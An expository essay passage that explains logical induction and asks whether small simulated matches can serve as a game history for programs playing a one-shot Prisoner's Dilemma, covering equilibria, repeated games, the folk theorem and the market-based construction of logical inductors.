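# Logical induction and the problem of defining game histories

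## What is a game history, and why would a reasoner without one be hard to analyse?

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) set out the theory and gave an algorithm that meets its central requirement. Roughly, the requirement is that if the probabilities are treated as market prices, no quickly computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them. A reasoner that meets this requirement is called a logical inductor. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each player's result depends on what the others choose, is hard to apply to logical inductors. Game theorists explain cooperation between selfish players largely by the players' memory of earlier rounds, which they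 call the history of the game. A logical inductor learns mostly from computations, many of them small versions of the problem it faces, and it is not obvious which of these, if any, should count as earlier rounds.

Two computer programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each must cooperate or defect. Each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each has the other's source code and an hour of computing time. Running the other program in full would take longer than an hour, partly because the other program may spend its own hour running the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes an extreme case, in which two programs each try to find out the other's move and do the opposite. They will probably loop forever and never move.

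Each program can run smaller, similar matches, such as one between the same two programs with only a second or a minute of computing time, or one between other programs built along similar lines. Suppose that by the end of its hour the first program has run ten thousand of these matches, and that the programs resembling its opponent cooperated in nine thousand of them.

By the ordinary count, the first program has not seen this game before, since the two programs have never met and will not meet again. But it has run ten thousand matches against small versions of its opponent, which give it better grounds for a prediction than most people have after ten rounds with the same partner. It is less clear that the program can reciprocate, cooperating because those small versions cooperated. The opponent has run its own ten thousand matches, perhaps different ones and in a different order, and it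 isn't clear that any move in one program's matches answered a move in the other's.

### Uncertainty about what already follows

Each program is unsure of the other's move in the one-hour match. If the opponent uses no random numbers, the source code of the two programs fixes its move before the hour begins, so this is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement that logic already settles but that the reasoner has not worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the idea with a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss that we did not see, no amount of thinking will help, and somebody has to look at the coin. If the computer instead works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, our uncertainty is logical, and we can resolve it only by thinking.

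In slides for a talk on the theory, Garrabrant and colleagues compare the two kinds of uncertainty. The probability that a ten-sided die shows a 7 should be 10% after a minute's thought and still 10% after a day's. The probability that the tenth digit of the square root of 10 is a 7 might start at 10%, drop to 1% after a day, and end at zero.

Standard probability theory does not allow for the changing figure. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, in the logician's sense that the first cannot be true without the second. So a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who answers "10%" has broken the rule, though it is hard to see what better answer they could have given on the spot. Garrabrant and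 colleagues trace the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

Philosophers call the assumption behind the rule logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* entry defines a logically omniscient agent as one who, knowing a set of statements, also knows everything that follows from them, including every theorem. Jaakko Hintikka, who founded the modern logic of knowledge, noted in 1962 that people don't meet this standard, because someone may know one thing and fail to see that it entails another. Philosophers still disagree about how much this matters. *The problem of logical omniscience* (Estrup, 2025) argues that the difficulty is broader and deeper than its usual treatment in epistemology and logic suggests.

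*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between 0.6 for certain and a payment equal to the 10<sup>100</sup>th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The only advice standard decision theory offers is to compute the digit, which nobody can do. The sensible choice is to treat the digit as a fair coin flip, value the payment at 0.5, and take the 0.6.

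Assuming logical omniscience can lead to contradiction as well as being unrealistic, as a second example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows. An agent chooses between a certain payoff of 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the certain 1/2 in this very problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is logically omniscient, so it knows what it will choose. If it will choose the 1/2, the other option pays 1, so it should take that instead. If it will choose the other option, that option pays 0, so it should take the 1/2. Either way it does something other than what it knew it would do, so no such agent exists. The example is artificial, but games involve the same kind of self-reference, because each player is reasoning about a player who is reasoning about it. Garrabrant and colleagues' slides list the two main equilibrium concepts of game theory among the tools that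 presume logically omniscient agents.

### Games with one round

Those two concepts are Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium, and small tables are enough to explain both. Here is the Prisoner's Dilemma with its usual payoffs. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
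| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so two self-interested players get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice, and mutual defection is the only one here. The players move "simultaneously". As *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points out, game theorists mean only that each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, whether or not they choose at the same time.

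Chicken is a less hopeless game. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The following payoffs are one common choice.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to go straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other goes straight. That gives two Nash equilibria, one in each driver's favour. In a third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, a driver earns an average of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3 by swerving and 7 × 2/3 = 14/3 by going straight, so neither driver has a reason to change.

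They can do better with outside help. Suppose a referee picks one of three outcomes at random, each with probability 1/3: both swerve, only the row driver swerves, or only the column driver swerves. The referee then tells each driver privately what to do. A driver who hears "straight" knows the other has heard "swerve", and so does best by obeying. A driver who hears "swerve" knows the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Obeying then earns an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and disobeying earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying, so the referee's scheme is a correlated equilibrium. Each driver earns 5 on average, and no mixture of the three Nash equilibria gives both drivers that much.

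The general definition has the same shape. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, write $\psi(s)$ for the probability of the joint move $s$, and $u^i$ for player $i$'s payoff. The distribution $\psi$ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every pair of moves $j$ and $k$,

$$\sum_{s:\, s^i=j} \psi(s)\,\big[u^i(k, s^{-i}) - u^i(s)\big] \le 0.$$

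Here $s^{-i}$ stands for the moves of everyone except $i$. In words, when the device assigns $j$ to a player, switching to $k$ does not raise that player's average payoff. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' moves are statistically independent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the wider concept adds no equilibria, because a player told to cooperate always gains by defecting.

### Games with many rounds

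Cooperation becomes possible when the same players play the same game more than once. After round $t$, the history is the list $h_t = (s_1, s_2, \dots, s_t)$, where each entry records what all the players did in that round. In the repeated game, a strategy is a function that takes any history, including the empty one before the first round, and returns a move or a probability for each move. Ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma have 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible histories, and a strategy has to specify what to do after each of them, including those that will never occur.

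Repetition alone isn't enough for cooperation. If both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds, they will defect in the tenth, since nothing comes after it. Nothing they do in the ninth can then change what happens in the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument depends heavily on what the players know about each other. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that with a very small doubt about the players' payoffs, a long finite game can have equilibria close to any result that gives each player at least what they could secure alone.

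The usual way to avoid the problem is to have no known last round. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. Mathematically, this is the same as players valuing a payoff one round later at δ times its face value. This δ is the discount factor.

Now consider the strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever. If both players use it, each earns 3 in every round, and the discounted total is

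$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

A player who defects today gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ gives

$$3 \ge 5(1-\delta) + \delta, \quad\text{so}\quad \delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because the player will then face the same comparison. The threat is also believable, because once somebody has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect.

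Tit-for-tat is a gentler strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous when it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once, accept one round of punishment and return to cooperating, which earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. This is unprofitable only if $3 + 3\delta \ge 5$, so δ must be at least 2/3. But the patience that deters a first defection also makes it unprofitable to punish one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in general terms. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once and the other retaliates as the strategy requires, they then take turns defecting, and the retaliator earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Overlooking the defection would earn 3 in every round, which is worth more for any δ above 2/3.

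Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are two of a vast number of equilibrium strategies. Rasmusen (1992) summarises the folk theorem as the result that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. Versions of the theorem differ in how they define "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium". The usual version for two players is that, if both are patient enough, any average payoffs can arise in equilibrium as long as the game can produce them and each player gets more than the other could hold them down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, because a player can always get at least 1 by defecting.

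The condition allows many outcomes. For example, if the row player always cooperates while the column player alternates between cooperating and defecting, the row player averages 1.5 and the column player 4. Although this looks like exploitation, the row player still gets more than the 1 from mutual defection, and two sufficiently patient players can sustain the arrangement by threatening to defect forever if either departs from it. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as is mutual cooperation in any fraction of the rounds.

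Because a repeated game can have many equilibria, players face the problem of equilibrium selection. If I know only that my opponent is rational and patient, I know almost nothing about what they will do. People partly solve this problem by watching how their opponents play. After twenty rounds of being exploited every other round, a player has a fair idea which equilibrium they are in. So the history makes the many equilibria possible, and it is also the players' main evidence about which one they are in.

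### What the list of past moves supplies

Without a history, a strategy in the repeated-game sense has no input. Someone analysing the two programs with their hour of computing time could then fall back on the one-round game, where the answer is mutual defection. But that answer leaves out the ten thousand small matches, and the equilibrium concept behind it assumes players who don't need them. Alternatively, treating the small matches as rounds would bring in the theory of repeated games, including the folk theorem, but only if the matches can replace rounds in the calculations above. There are five things to check before making that substitution.

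**The history is ordered.** Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so the history must have a last move. Suppose the other player has cooperated twice and defected once. Tit-for-tat defects if the defection came last and cooperates if it came first.

A game history records particular moves. Grim trigger responds very differently to one defection in a thousand rounds than to none, although the two give nearly the same estimate of how often the opponent defects. Some strategies need less information. Hart and Mas-Colell study a procedure in which players shift towards moves that would have served them better in the past. A player who uses it needs only their own payoffs, their own latest move and the frequencies of past joint moves. If everyone follows the procedure, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means defection,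 so players who learn in this way from statistical summaries lose the cooperation that repetition was supposed to explain. However, reacting to single moves makes players vulnerable to errors. When two tit-for-tat players each have a small chance of doing the opposite of what they intend, one slip sets off a long run of retaliation, and over time their average payoff drops from 3 to 2.25.

**The players share the history.** Each of them can look at the same list, work out what the other's strategy prescribes next, and know that the other can do the same. Hart and Mas-Colell call this common history a natural coordination device, and give it as one reason not to expect players who learn from it to end up moving independently. Players can share a history without seeing each other's moves. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved a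 folk theorem for players who all see the same public outcome, which depends on everyone's moves and on chance, as when partners see the firm's profits but not each other's effort. Their main condition is that, for some patterns of play, no deviation by one player produces the same probabilities of outcomes as a deviation by another. Otherwise the players couldn't tell whom to punish.

**A game history concerns the same players and the same game.** Grim trigger deters defection because it punishes the player who defected. If I punish a stranger because someone similar once cheated me, I may be predicting the stranger's behaviour reasonably, but I am not giving them a reason to have behaved better. Changing the game causes a similar difficulty. The threshold of 1/2 comes from the payoffs 5, 3 and 1, so with different payoffs the same record of cooperation might call for a different reply.

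Players have an incentive to cooperate because today's move becomes part of the history that later decisions depend on. In the grim trigger calculation, a player who defects loses only in the later rounds, earning 1 instead of 3 because the other player has seen the defection. If no later decision depended on the present move, the player would compare 5 for defecting with 3 for cooperating, as in a single round, and would have no reason to cooperate even with a complete, correctly ordered record of the past.

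## What is a logical inductor?

Each of the two programs in the one-hour match needs a probability for a move that it has no time to compute. A logical inductor assigns such probabilities to every sentence in a formal language and revises them each day. A day is a stretch of computation and need not include a round of any game.

### Sentences as shares

The language must be rich enough to describe arithmetic and computer programs, so its sentences include "1 + 1 = 2", "program A cooperates with program B", and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market where a share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every share and must buy and sell at that price. The price is also the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true, so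 $\mathbb{P}_{12}(\phi) = 0.75$ means that on day 12 a share in the sentence φ costs 75 cents and the reasoner thinks φ is 75% likely to be true.

Posting every price separates what the reasoner already knows from what it could work out. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner as someone with a huge spreadsheet that has a row for each sentence. Each day, the reasoner fills in a new column.

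A logical inductor learns which sentences are true from a deductive process, a list of sentences that grows over time. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The deductive process could also be a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. It could even include observations, such as the pixels of a webcam image, so a player can add moves that it has seen.

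Most sentences will go unproved for a long time, and some forever, so shares need a value in the meantime. The method is to consider every "world", or assignment of true or false to each sentence, that is still plausible. A world is plausible on day n if it marks everything on that day's list true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", so that exactly one of φ and "not φ" is true.

This is a deliberately low standard. Suppose nobody has yet worked out the 87,653rd digit of π. In some plausible worlds it is a 7, and in others it is a 3. There may even be plausible worlds where it is both, because "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is a 3" are separate sentences, and it takes some reasoning to show that they conflict. A limited reasoner can rule out such worlds only as the list grows.

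### When does a trader exploit the market?

A trader is a program that places orders each day, and its orders can depend on all the prices so far, including that day's. The definition only covers efficiently computable traders. Their computing time can grow from day to day, but on day n it must stay within some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵, which rules out a search that doubles in length every day.

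In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and a share of Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third. It pays 3.60 dollars and receives 1.13, for a net cost of 2.47. While "1 + 1 = 2" is not yet on the list, in some plausible worlds the trader's four shares are worthless and it owes four dollars on the shares it sold, for a total loss of 6.47 dollars. Once "1 + 1 = 2" is on the list, the four shares are worth four dollars and the trader owes nothing on "1 + 1 ≠ 2". Its profit is then 0.53 dollars if Goldbach's conjecture is true and 1.53 if it is false.

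A trader therefore has many net worths at once, one for each plausible world. It exploits the market if these net worths, taken over all days, have a floor but no ceiling. In symbols, write $T_i$ for the trade on day $i$, including the cash that changes hands, and $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ for the value of a set of holdings in the world $\mathbb{W}$. Exploitation means that the set

$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\}$$

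is bounded below but not above.

Suppose the price of φ and the price of "not φ" both stay at 0.40. A trader can buy one share of each for 0.80. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth one dollar and the trader gains 20 cents. If it does this every day, it is up 20 dollars after 100 days and 2,000 dollars after 10,000 days, and its net worth never drops below zero. The profit doesn't depend on whether φ is true or what φ means, and φ never has to be proved or refuted. If both prices were 0.60, the trader could make the same profit by selling the pair for 1.20 and owing one dollar.

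Other mispricings take longer to exploit. If "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 and its proof arrives on day 50, a trader who buys one share a day is down 24.50 on day 49 in the plausible worlds where the sentence is false. This is the trader's largest possible loss, because those worlds stop being plausible the next day. From then on, every share the trader has bought or will buy at that price earns a profit of 0.50.

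The definition also counts profits that nobody will ever collect. Suppose the axioms allow any combination of truth values for an endless series of sentences, and a market prices the sentences like independent fair coins. On day n, a trader buys one share in "the first n of these are all true" for $(1/2)^n$ dollars, so it never spends more than a dollar in total. The world where all the sentences are true stays plausible forever, and in that world the trader's shares are worth n dollars by day n, so it exploits the market.

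"They are all true" is a simple pattern that could be correct, but under the fair-coin prices its probability shrinks to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues think a good reasoner should leave some probability for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. The market is therefore penalised for these prices, which seems harsh because no proof will ever show that the trader was right.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Any market that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor.

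The logical induction criterion is related to the Dutch book argument for ordinary probability theory. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss, and the argument is that a rational person's probabilities should make one impossible. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this is implausibly strict, because a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book by knowing a single logical fact that the other person doesn't. The logical induction criterion is more lenient because it only rules out unbounded profits by bookmakers who find their bets in polynomial time.

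Even so, a lot follows from it. Prices must converge, because if the price of φ fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time. In the limit, every theorem has a price of 1, every refutable sentence has a price of 0, and the prices together obey the laws of probability. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that logical inductors learn patterns faster than the deductive process can prove them and come to trust their own reasoning. The original paper lists ten properties that all follow from the requirement that the prices not be exploitable. Earlier writers on logical uncertainty had proposed several of these properties.

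### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a market for every deductive process and prove that it satisfies the criterion. Their algorithm has three components: MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker is given a single trader's orders at every possible set of prices, and it looks for prices at which those orders can't earn anything. To see that such prices exist, suppose we adjust each price by the number of shares the trader orders, up if it buys and down if it sells, without going above 1 or below 0. Suppose there is only one sentence, and the trader orders 0.7 − p shares when the price is p. At a price of 0.50 it buys 0.20 shares, which moves the price to 0.70, where it orders nothing and the price stays. A trader that orders 2 − p shares buys at any price, which pushes the price up to 1. At that price, it pays a dollar for something that can't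 be worth more than a dollar.

The prices of several sentences mark a point in a cube with one dimension per sentence. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous map from the cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. At that point the trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it can't profit in any world. MarketMaker can't always write down the exact point, so it tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day n. Over all days, the trader then gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar.

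The criterion, though, covers infinitely many traders, so TradingFirm merges them into one. There is no general way to tell which programs run in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial and stops the program at the time limit set by the polynomial. Only the first n entries on the list trade on day n.

If the firm just added up every trader's orders, one trader could make a dollar a day while another lost a dollar a day. The firm would break even, and we would learn nothing about the first trader from the firm's failure to make money. Budgeter prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars and scaling down any order that could take the trader below −b in a plausible world. Suppose a trader with a budget of five dollars is already down three in some plausible world, and today's order could lose another four there. The trader has only two dollars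 left in that world, so Budgeter halves the order.

Since nobody knows in advance how large a budget a good trader needs, the firm runs a copy of each trader with every whole-number budget. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, so the most the firm can ever lose is

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2 \text{ dollars.}$$

Now suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploits the market. One of its budgeted copies must then exploit the market too. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profits and loses at most two dollars on everyone else, so the firm's profits are also unlimited. But MarketMaker sets each day's prices against the firm's orders, which keeps the firm's total gain to a dollar. That is a contradiction, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. (The firm itself is much too slow to be on its own list.)

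### Sentences about their own price

Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous maps, so the definition of a trader requires its orders to change continuously with prices. The trader in the example of φ and "not φ" can meet this requirement by making its order equal to the mispricing. When the pair costs 0.80, it buys 0.2 of a pair and makes 4 cents a day, which still adds up without limit. When the pair costs 1.10, it sells 0.1 of a pair.

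The requirement matters most for sentences that refer to their own price. A program computes the market's prices, and the language can describe programs, so a technique of Gödel's lets us write a sentence χ that is true exactly when the price of χ on day n is below 0.50. If the price that day is 0.30, χ is true and a share is worth a dollar, but if the price is 0.70, χ is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought below 0.50 and sold at 0.50 or above would profit at any price, so MarketMaker could not set a price that prevented this.

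A continuous trader can't switch so abruptly. It might buy one share at 0.49, sell one share at 0.51, and scale its orders linearly in between, so that it makes no trade at 0.50. In effect, traders can read prices only to a limited precision.

Suppose that for each day n there is a sentence saying that its own price on day n is below 0.80. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of the nth sentence approaches 0.80 as n grows, and that the running proportion of these sentences that are true keeps coming back to about 80%. If nearly all of them were true, some trader would notice and make money by buying. Their analogy is a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. Being confident that you will would put your probability above 80% and make the claim false, while being confident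 that you won't would put it below 80% and make the claim true. So your probability stays near 80%, and you remain unsure what the scanner will show.

Games often produce loops like this. The logically omniscient agent in Oesterheld and colleagues' example could not exist, because knowing its choice would give it a reason to choose differently. A logical inductor can assign a stable probability in such a case, but this doesn't yet settle how an agent should act on it.

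### How good a model of a bounded reasoner is it?

Only the traders have to be fast. To check a list of prices, the algorithm has to value the firm's orders under every combination of truth values for the sentences involved, which is over a billion combinations for just 30 sentences. It may have to reject a vast number of lists before finding one that works, then start again the next day with more traders. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. Even the limit on the traders is generous, since n<sup>100</sup> is a polynomial and a trader could therefore be allowed 10<sup>100</sup> steps on day 10.

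The lack of early guarantees is a more serious problem for predicting what a logical inductor will do in a game. Exploitation requires unlimited profit, which a trader can't make in a finite number of days. A logical inductor therefore remains one even if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so some logical inductors price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for the first million days.

The algorithm in the existence proof limits its early mistakes only weakly. Suppose the trader who buys φ and "not φ" together for 0.80 each day is number k on the firm's list. It never loses money, so all its budgeted copies trade in full, and their weights add up to $2^{-k}$. The firm can gain at most one dollar overall and lose at most two on the other traders, so this trader's total profit can't exceed $3 \times 2^k$ dollars. If k is 10, the limit is 3,072 dollars, and reaching it at 20 cents a day would take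 15,360 days. If k is 100, it would take about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> days. Some other trader might correct the prices much sooner, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The order of the list is also arbitrary, and it affects early prices, sometimes enough to change what an agent chooses.

A cleverer algorithm couldn't fix this completely. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether its price was outside the margin after the calculated day. If the sentence is a theorem, we will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price tends to a limit below 1, so it will eventually fail one of these checks. But no program can sort theorems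 from non-theorems in general, so no program can calculate these days, whatever logical inductor we use.

There is also no obvious way to direct a logical inductor at a particular question. A player with an hour to decide would want to spend it thinking about this opponent's move, but the algorithm works through its traders in order, regardless of what they trade. Garrabrant and colleagues expected that logical inductors could already replace logically omniscient reasoners in theoretical models, including those in game theory. That seems reasonable for questions about what players believe in the long run. It is harder to see how it would work for the one-hour match, because the criterion sets no requirement for how good the estimate must be when the hour ends.

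Ten years after the original paper, researchers were still building on logical induction and disagreeing about how much it explains. *Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (Ngo, 2026) describes agents whose beliefs are consistent with closely related beliefs but not necessarily with all their other beliefs. Theories that give an agent a single probability distribution don't allow for this. Ngo names two frameworks that do, including logical induction, which the paper calls Garrabrant induction.

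*Two Paths from Logical Induction* (Vazquez Nuñez, 2026) opens a sequence written under Ngo's mentorship in the alignment research programme MATS. Vazquez Nuñez is also optimistic about using logical induction to study agents, but argues that the criterion is far too demanding for a bounded mind. The algorithm can't permanently ignore any trader, however obscure, because even a trader whose profits grow extremely slowly exploits the market if those profits grow without limit. Humans, by contrast, ignore most possible lines of thought. Vazquez Nuñez also doubts that anyone could approximate the algorithm well, since it amounts to trying everything.

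One of the examples concerns the binary digits of a number such as π. The digits look random, and a sensible bounded reasoner would give each one a probability of 1/2 until it computed it. A logical inductor's prices have to become accurate about the nth digit by day n, once n is large enough. This is correct, but Vazquez Nuñez's claim that it happens for any computable sequence is too broad. Known methods can compute the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so a trader can work out the answer by day n and bet on it. If the sentence for day n concerned digit number 2<sup>n</sup> instead, known methods would take too long, and the price would approach 1/2 as long as no efficient trader could predict the digits. The criterion therefore requires a reasoner to keep up with every polynomial-time calculation, though not to know everything computable. This is still a lot to ask, because it includes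 huge numbers of calculations that nobody has any reason to do.

People judge the plausibility of unproved conjectures all the time, and they are often good at it. Before anyone can ask how a limited mind does this well, somebody has to define what doing it well means. Garrabrant and colleagues found that a major obstacle in the field was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution. Earlier writers had listed desirable properties, but some of these turned out to be incompatible. For example, no computable method can both be consistent in the limit and become certain of every true generalisation as it sees more examples.

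They compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can run. Its method of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is nonetheless now common in statistics and machine learning. I. J. Good and others had worked on logical uncertainty for decades without a standard of this kind, so the reply is a good defence of the criterion as a definition. It is less helpful for predicting how a particular program with an hour of computing time will play, because the program could fall well short of the standard in many ways.

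A weaker criterion might describe such a program better. The construction works with other sets of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested choosing a limited subject, using a collection of very fast traders, finding the prices with a standard approximation method, and testing whether the result learned to respect logical patterns. In 2016 they described this as an open empirical question. Vazquez Nuñez proposed listing the traders in order of simplicity and requiring only that no simple trader can exploit the market, but had not yet found a version that seemed principled.

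## How does a logical inductor judge a case it has not computed?

A person who had watched ten thousand small matches would probably judge the one-hour match by analogy, asking how the most similar small matches ended. A logical inductor arrives at something similar without measuring how alike two matches are. It relies on traders whose rules cover both the small matches and the one-hour match. The money they win or lose on the small matches determines how far they can move the price of the one-hour match.

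### Patterns in place of similarity

Garrabrant and colleagues describe how little information the algorithm receives. The basic sentences of arithmetic are numbered in any fixed order, and the algorithm is connected to a theorem prover. Each day it receives only a set of statements such as "number 8,517 is false" or "number 92,305 or number 19,666 is true". It is not told when two of the numbers stand for sentences about the same program.

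The traders make that connection. They include every polynomial-time trading program, so one of them buys exactly the sentences stating that a certain kind of program cooperates. These sentences must form an efficiently computable sequence, meaning that some program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. This restriction is mild, because a sentence like "A cooperates with B when each has n seconds" is quick to write, however long the match takes to run.

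The same case usually belongs to many such sequences. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that a program outputs 17 on input 32. This claim belongs to one sequence that varies only the input and another that varies only the output. For the one-hour match, one sequence varies the time limit, another varies the opponent, and a third varies the payoffs. Each sequence suggests a different set of precedents, which may support different judgments about the case.

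Suppose one trader's rule implies that the opponent will cooperate with probability 0.9, and another's implies 0.4. At a price of p, the first orders 8 × (0.9 − p) shares in "the opponent cooperates" and the second orders 2 × (0.4 − p). If nobody else trades, the orders cancel at a price of 0.80, where the first trader buys 0.8 shares and the second sells 0.8. The price is a weighted average of the two estimates. The first counts four times as much because that trader places orders four times as large for the same gap between its estimate and the price.

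Each copy of a trader has a budget that limits the size of its orders. Winnings add to the budget and losses use it up, so a trader whose rule keeps failing on settled cases loses its influence on unsettled ones.

Some useful traders make no prediction about the case, like the one that bought φ and "not φ" together because their combined price was too low. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is an important difference from earlier methods of combining expert predictions, because a trader can correct one small part of the market's beliefs without predicting anything.

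### When the pattern has no exceptions

Suppose that every sentence in an efficiently computable sequence is a theorem, but the proofs get longer so quickly that the proof of the nth sentence arrives on day 10<sup>n</sup>. Suppose also that a share in the nth sentence costs $0.90 or less on day n. Anyone who buys a share gains at least $0.10, because it will be worth $1 when the proof arrives.

The trader should not buy a share every day, because its possible losses would keep growing. At 0.90 dollars each, a thousand shares cost 900 dollars by day 1,000, when only three of the sentences have proofs. In a plausible world where the other 997 are false, the trader has lost 897 dollars. Exploitation requires a limit on losses, so the trader has to wait for a proof of each sentence it buys before buying another. It buys a share of the first sentence on day 1 and collects on day 10, then buys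 a share of the tenth sentence and collects on day 10<sup>10</sup>, and so on. It never risks more than 0.90 dollars, and its profit grows by at least 0.10 dollars each time, without limit.

No logical inductor can allow this, so from some day on, the nth sentence must cost more than 0.90 on day n. The same argument works for 0.99, or for any other price below 1. If $\phi_n$ is the nth sentence, then

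$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) = 1.$$

Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem provability induction. For a sequence of sentences that the axioms refute, the corresponding limit is 0.

The inductor becomes confident long before the proofs arrive. In this example, the proof of sentence 1,000 is due on day 10<sup>1,000</sup>, but once the inductor has learned the pattern, it gives each new sentence n a high probability by day n. It also learns to give sentence n² a high probability by day n, because sentences 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on form another efficiently computable sequence.

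The theorem does not specify when the inductor will learn the pattern. The trader in the example is extremely slow, since its third purchase pays off only on day 10 to the power 10<sup>10</sup>. Garrabrant and colleagues note that cleverer traders would profit sooner.

"Logical Induction" compares the process to G. H. Hardy's dealings with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced striking mathematical claims, often without rigorous proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

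The theorem also covers patterns that nobody can prove in general. For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though the axioms are too weak to prove that it always does. Running the program on any one input proves the pattern for that input, and a logical inductor comes to expect the pattern on each new input. Likewise, if A cooperates with B at every time limit, running any one match proves that A cooperates in it. The inductor's price for cooperation in the n-second match then approaches 1 as n grows, even without an explanation of why A cooperates.

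### When the pattern has exceptions

In the original example, nine thousand of the ten thousand small matches ended in cooperation. A probability of 0.90 is a good estimate for the next match unless the reasoner has some way to tell the cooperators from the defectors.

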